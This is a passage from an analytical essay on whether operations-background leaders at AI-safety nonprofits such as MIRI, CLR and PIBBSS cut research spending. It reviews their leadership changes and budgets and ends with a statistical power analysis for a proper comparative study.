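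Bourgon may still have affected how quickly and how well MIRI made the change. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) presented his promotion as coinciding with the new strategy, and Soares had expected him to make better use of the new political openings. Bourgon took part in one of the US Senate's AI forums in 2023 and later had to hire people for work MIRI had rarely done. If Soares had stayed, MIRI might have carried out the same strategy more slowly.

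### Three people with research budgets

MIRI's leaders also disagreed about which technical research was worth funding. In October 2023, MIRI reported that its board was giving Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon each a research budget to balance their different views, in addition to the research that MIRI funded as a whole.

Bourgon could therefore back research that neither of the others found promising, which is unusual for someone who came up through operations. He had spent eleven years listening to MIRI's researchers argue, so he probably had a better idea of what to fund than a COO hired from a bank would have had. But Soares and Yudkowsky could fund work that Bourgon would have rejected. If the three budgets were equal, two-thirds of the money was outside the chief executive's control. MIRI gave no amounts, so the budgets may have been small, and it described the arrangement as current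 in 2023, so it may have ended since.

Both researchers kept formal power too. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, a change MIRI made because his views already heavily influenced its strategy. Soares, now President, also had a seat on the board, but Bourgon did not. Bourgon answered to two people with strong opinions about what MIRI should do who could, together with other board members, replace him.

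Even MIRI's ordinary budget doesn't seem to follow one person's priorities. The employee who answered the fundraiser's critic wrote that different people and groups inside MIRI champion different projects, and that MIRI considers whether a proposed project is worth doing and then looks for the money. This was the employee's personal view, but it is consistent with three people at MIRI funding research separately.

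### MIRI's priorities up to 2026

MIRI kept to the direction it had announced. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) said its new focus was informing policymakers and the public, and a member of its communications team wrote that it was doing much less alignment research than before. Its main project in 2025 was a book by Soares and Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. By December 2025, it was supporting only "a small amount" of in-house alignment research (MIRI, 2025).

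MIRI's median budget projection for 2026 was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure included most of its governance work, such as studies of how countries could monitor AI chips and enforce a halt to AI development. MIRI was still doing research alongside its outreach, but much of that research had moved from making AI safe to working out how governments could stop that development.

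There is less evidence that Bourgon favored growth. Between 2019 and 2024, MIRI's yearly expenses were highest in 2020, at $7.7 million, and lowest in 2022, at $5.4 million, both while Soares was chief executive. Expenses were $6.5 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Annual Cash Burn* (2026), which draws on the tax filing. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, still less than in 2020, after more than two years under Bourgon.

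MIRI began to plan for faster growth at the end of 2025, when it held its first fundraiser in six years and advertised for two to eight more communications staff. The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million. Early in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together the gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. A leader from a research background would probably also have hired with that much new money, but perhaps would have hired different people.

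By June 2026 MIRI had launched AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) explains that the wider coverage is meant to attract readers who don't yet think about extinction. The same update lists six new papers by the governance team and several media appearances, mostly by Soares. Bourgon spoke at Yale and on Fox News. In the second half of the year, Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky jointly endorsed a statement on MIRI's behalf, which suggests all three still spoke for it.

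In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign that asks the public to reject the race to superintelligence. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, welcomed the spending on communications but complained that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also published long explanations on the *MIRI TGT Blog* in August and September, covering compute verification (checking how others use AI chips) and whether society will respond to warning signs from AI, so the video is limited evidence that leaders from operations undervalue careful argument.

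### A change of view that removed the leader

At the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), changed priorities led to a new chief executive. Jesse Clifton believed for six years that reducing s-risks was the most important work in the world, then concluded that nobody can tell whether it helps on balance. For example, research that makes AI systems better at bargaining might prevent a terrible conflict or help an aggressive system make more effective threats. If nobody can say which effect is larger, even in expectation, there is no clear reason to do the research.

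CLR's leadership changed because of a disagreement about research. The board still believed in the mission, so Clifton, a researcher, gave way to Tristan Cook, the head of community work, who became managing director. CLR narrowed its research within a year, and someone who looked only at the dates could wrongly conclude that a leader from program work had cut it back.

CLR did not abandon research afterwards either. In *Center on Long-Term Risk*, Cook (2025) still described CLR's main work as research on reducing conflict and promoting cooperation involving powerful AI systems. CLR was seeking $400,000 for 2026 to expand its empirical and conceptual research and its community work. Cook had also done research at CLR, so this is poor evidence about leaders who come from program posts.

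### An operations manager with half the top job

PIBBSS also published accounts of its work before and after its change of leadership. In July 2024, *New Executive Team & Board* announced that Dušan Nešić from operations and Lucas Teixeira from research would take over from PIBBSS's co-founder, Nora Ammann. Two years later, PIBBSS still ran research fellowships and had added longer research positions.

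An operations manager therefore shared the top job for some time without any visible loss of research. But Teixeira was in charge of research and Ammann had joined the board, so Nešić could hardly have cut research alone. A list of programs also doesn't show how much money each one received.

### What a proper test needs

A proper test would list leadership changes and compare two groups of organizations: those where someone from operations succeeded a researcher, and those where one researcher succeeded another. The best-documented cases that might fit the first group all have problems as evidence.

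| Organization | Change | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Soares to Bourgon, 2023 | The old research strategy had already failed, and Soares and Yudkowsky kept much of the power |
| METR | Barnes to Abele, 2024 | Abele went on leave after about ten months, and Barnes later returned to the top job |
| PIBBSS | Ammann to Nešić and Teixeira, 2024 | One successor came from operations and the other from research |
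| Center on Long-Term Risk | Clifton to Cook, with Taylor, 2025 | Cook had done both research and program work |

Including adjacent nonprofits would lengthen the list, but the share of spending that goes to a nonprofit's own research isn't a useful measure for all of them. BERI, for example, supports other people's research, so its own research would be close to 0% of spending under any chief executive.

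Research's share of spending is a readily available measure of a nonprofit's priorities, but it can hide a shift from alignment research to governance work, because both may be counted as research. American nonprofits have to report their total spending and describe their largest programs on their annual tax returns, so anyone can collect the figures for several years before and after a change. Research is about 28% of MIRI's projected 2026 budget. MIRI doesn't say how much of that is governance work, but if it were three-quarters (an invented figure), alignment research would be only 7% of the budget, and a study that used the 28% would miss most of the change.

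Staff can also move from one spending category to another without changing jobs. MIRI counted Soares and Yudkowsky among its roughly seven full-time communications staff in 2025. Their pay may once have counted as research, so a year of book publicity could lower research's share of spending even if MIRI dismissed no researchers. The study would need to divide spending into technical research, governance research, outreach and training, and apply the same rules to every organization. It should also decide how to treat rent and administration, which some organizations list separately and others spread across their programs.

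The study needs comparison organizations because the same events affect the whole field. Suppose research falls from 70% to 40% of spending at organizations where someone from operations took over in 2023, and from 70% to 50% where another researcher took over. The type of leader then explains at most 10 points of the 30-point fall, because the other 20 would probably have happened anyway as AI became a political issue. The study should also record when each organization first decided to change course, because at MIRI and CLR the doubts about research came before the new leader.

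### How large a difference the test could find

Suppose the study has ten organizations in each group and measures research's share of spending two years after the change. Even within a group the shares will vary a lot, say with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. By the usual standards, the study should have no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of finding a real one (its power). The smallest difference it can reliably detect is then roughly

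(1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ organizations per group).

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and 80% standards. With ten organizations per group, the result is 1.25 standard deviations. The exact figure is about 1.3, because researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from very few organizations. A difference of 1.3 standard deviations is 26 percentage points, as between spending 60% on research and 34%.

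| Organizations per group | Smallest difference likely to show up, in standard deviations | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 40 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 26 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 10 |

A 10-point difference would matter a good deal, since it amounts to $900,000 a year at a nonprofit that spends $9 million. But with ten organizations per group, the study would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference that size. If it did detect one, it would exaggerate it, because only a gap of about 19 points or more would count as statistically significant. A finding that leaders from operations cut research's share of spending by 20 points could easily come from a true difference half that size.

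Comparing each organization with its own past would make smaller differences detectable. Organizations that spend heavily on research one year usually do so the next, so changes in the share spent on research vary less than the share itself. If the correlation between the earlier and later shares is 0.8, the standard deviation of the changes is about 13 points instead of 20, and the study could detect a difference of about 17 points. It would still need ten organizations where someone from operations replaced a researcher. Among the four in the table, only Bourgon clearly came from operations and has held the job alone for more than a year.
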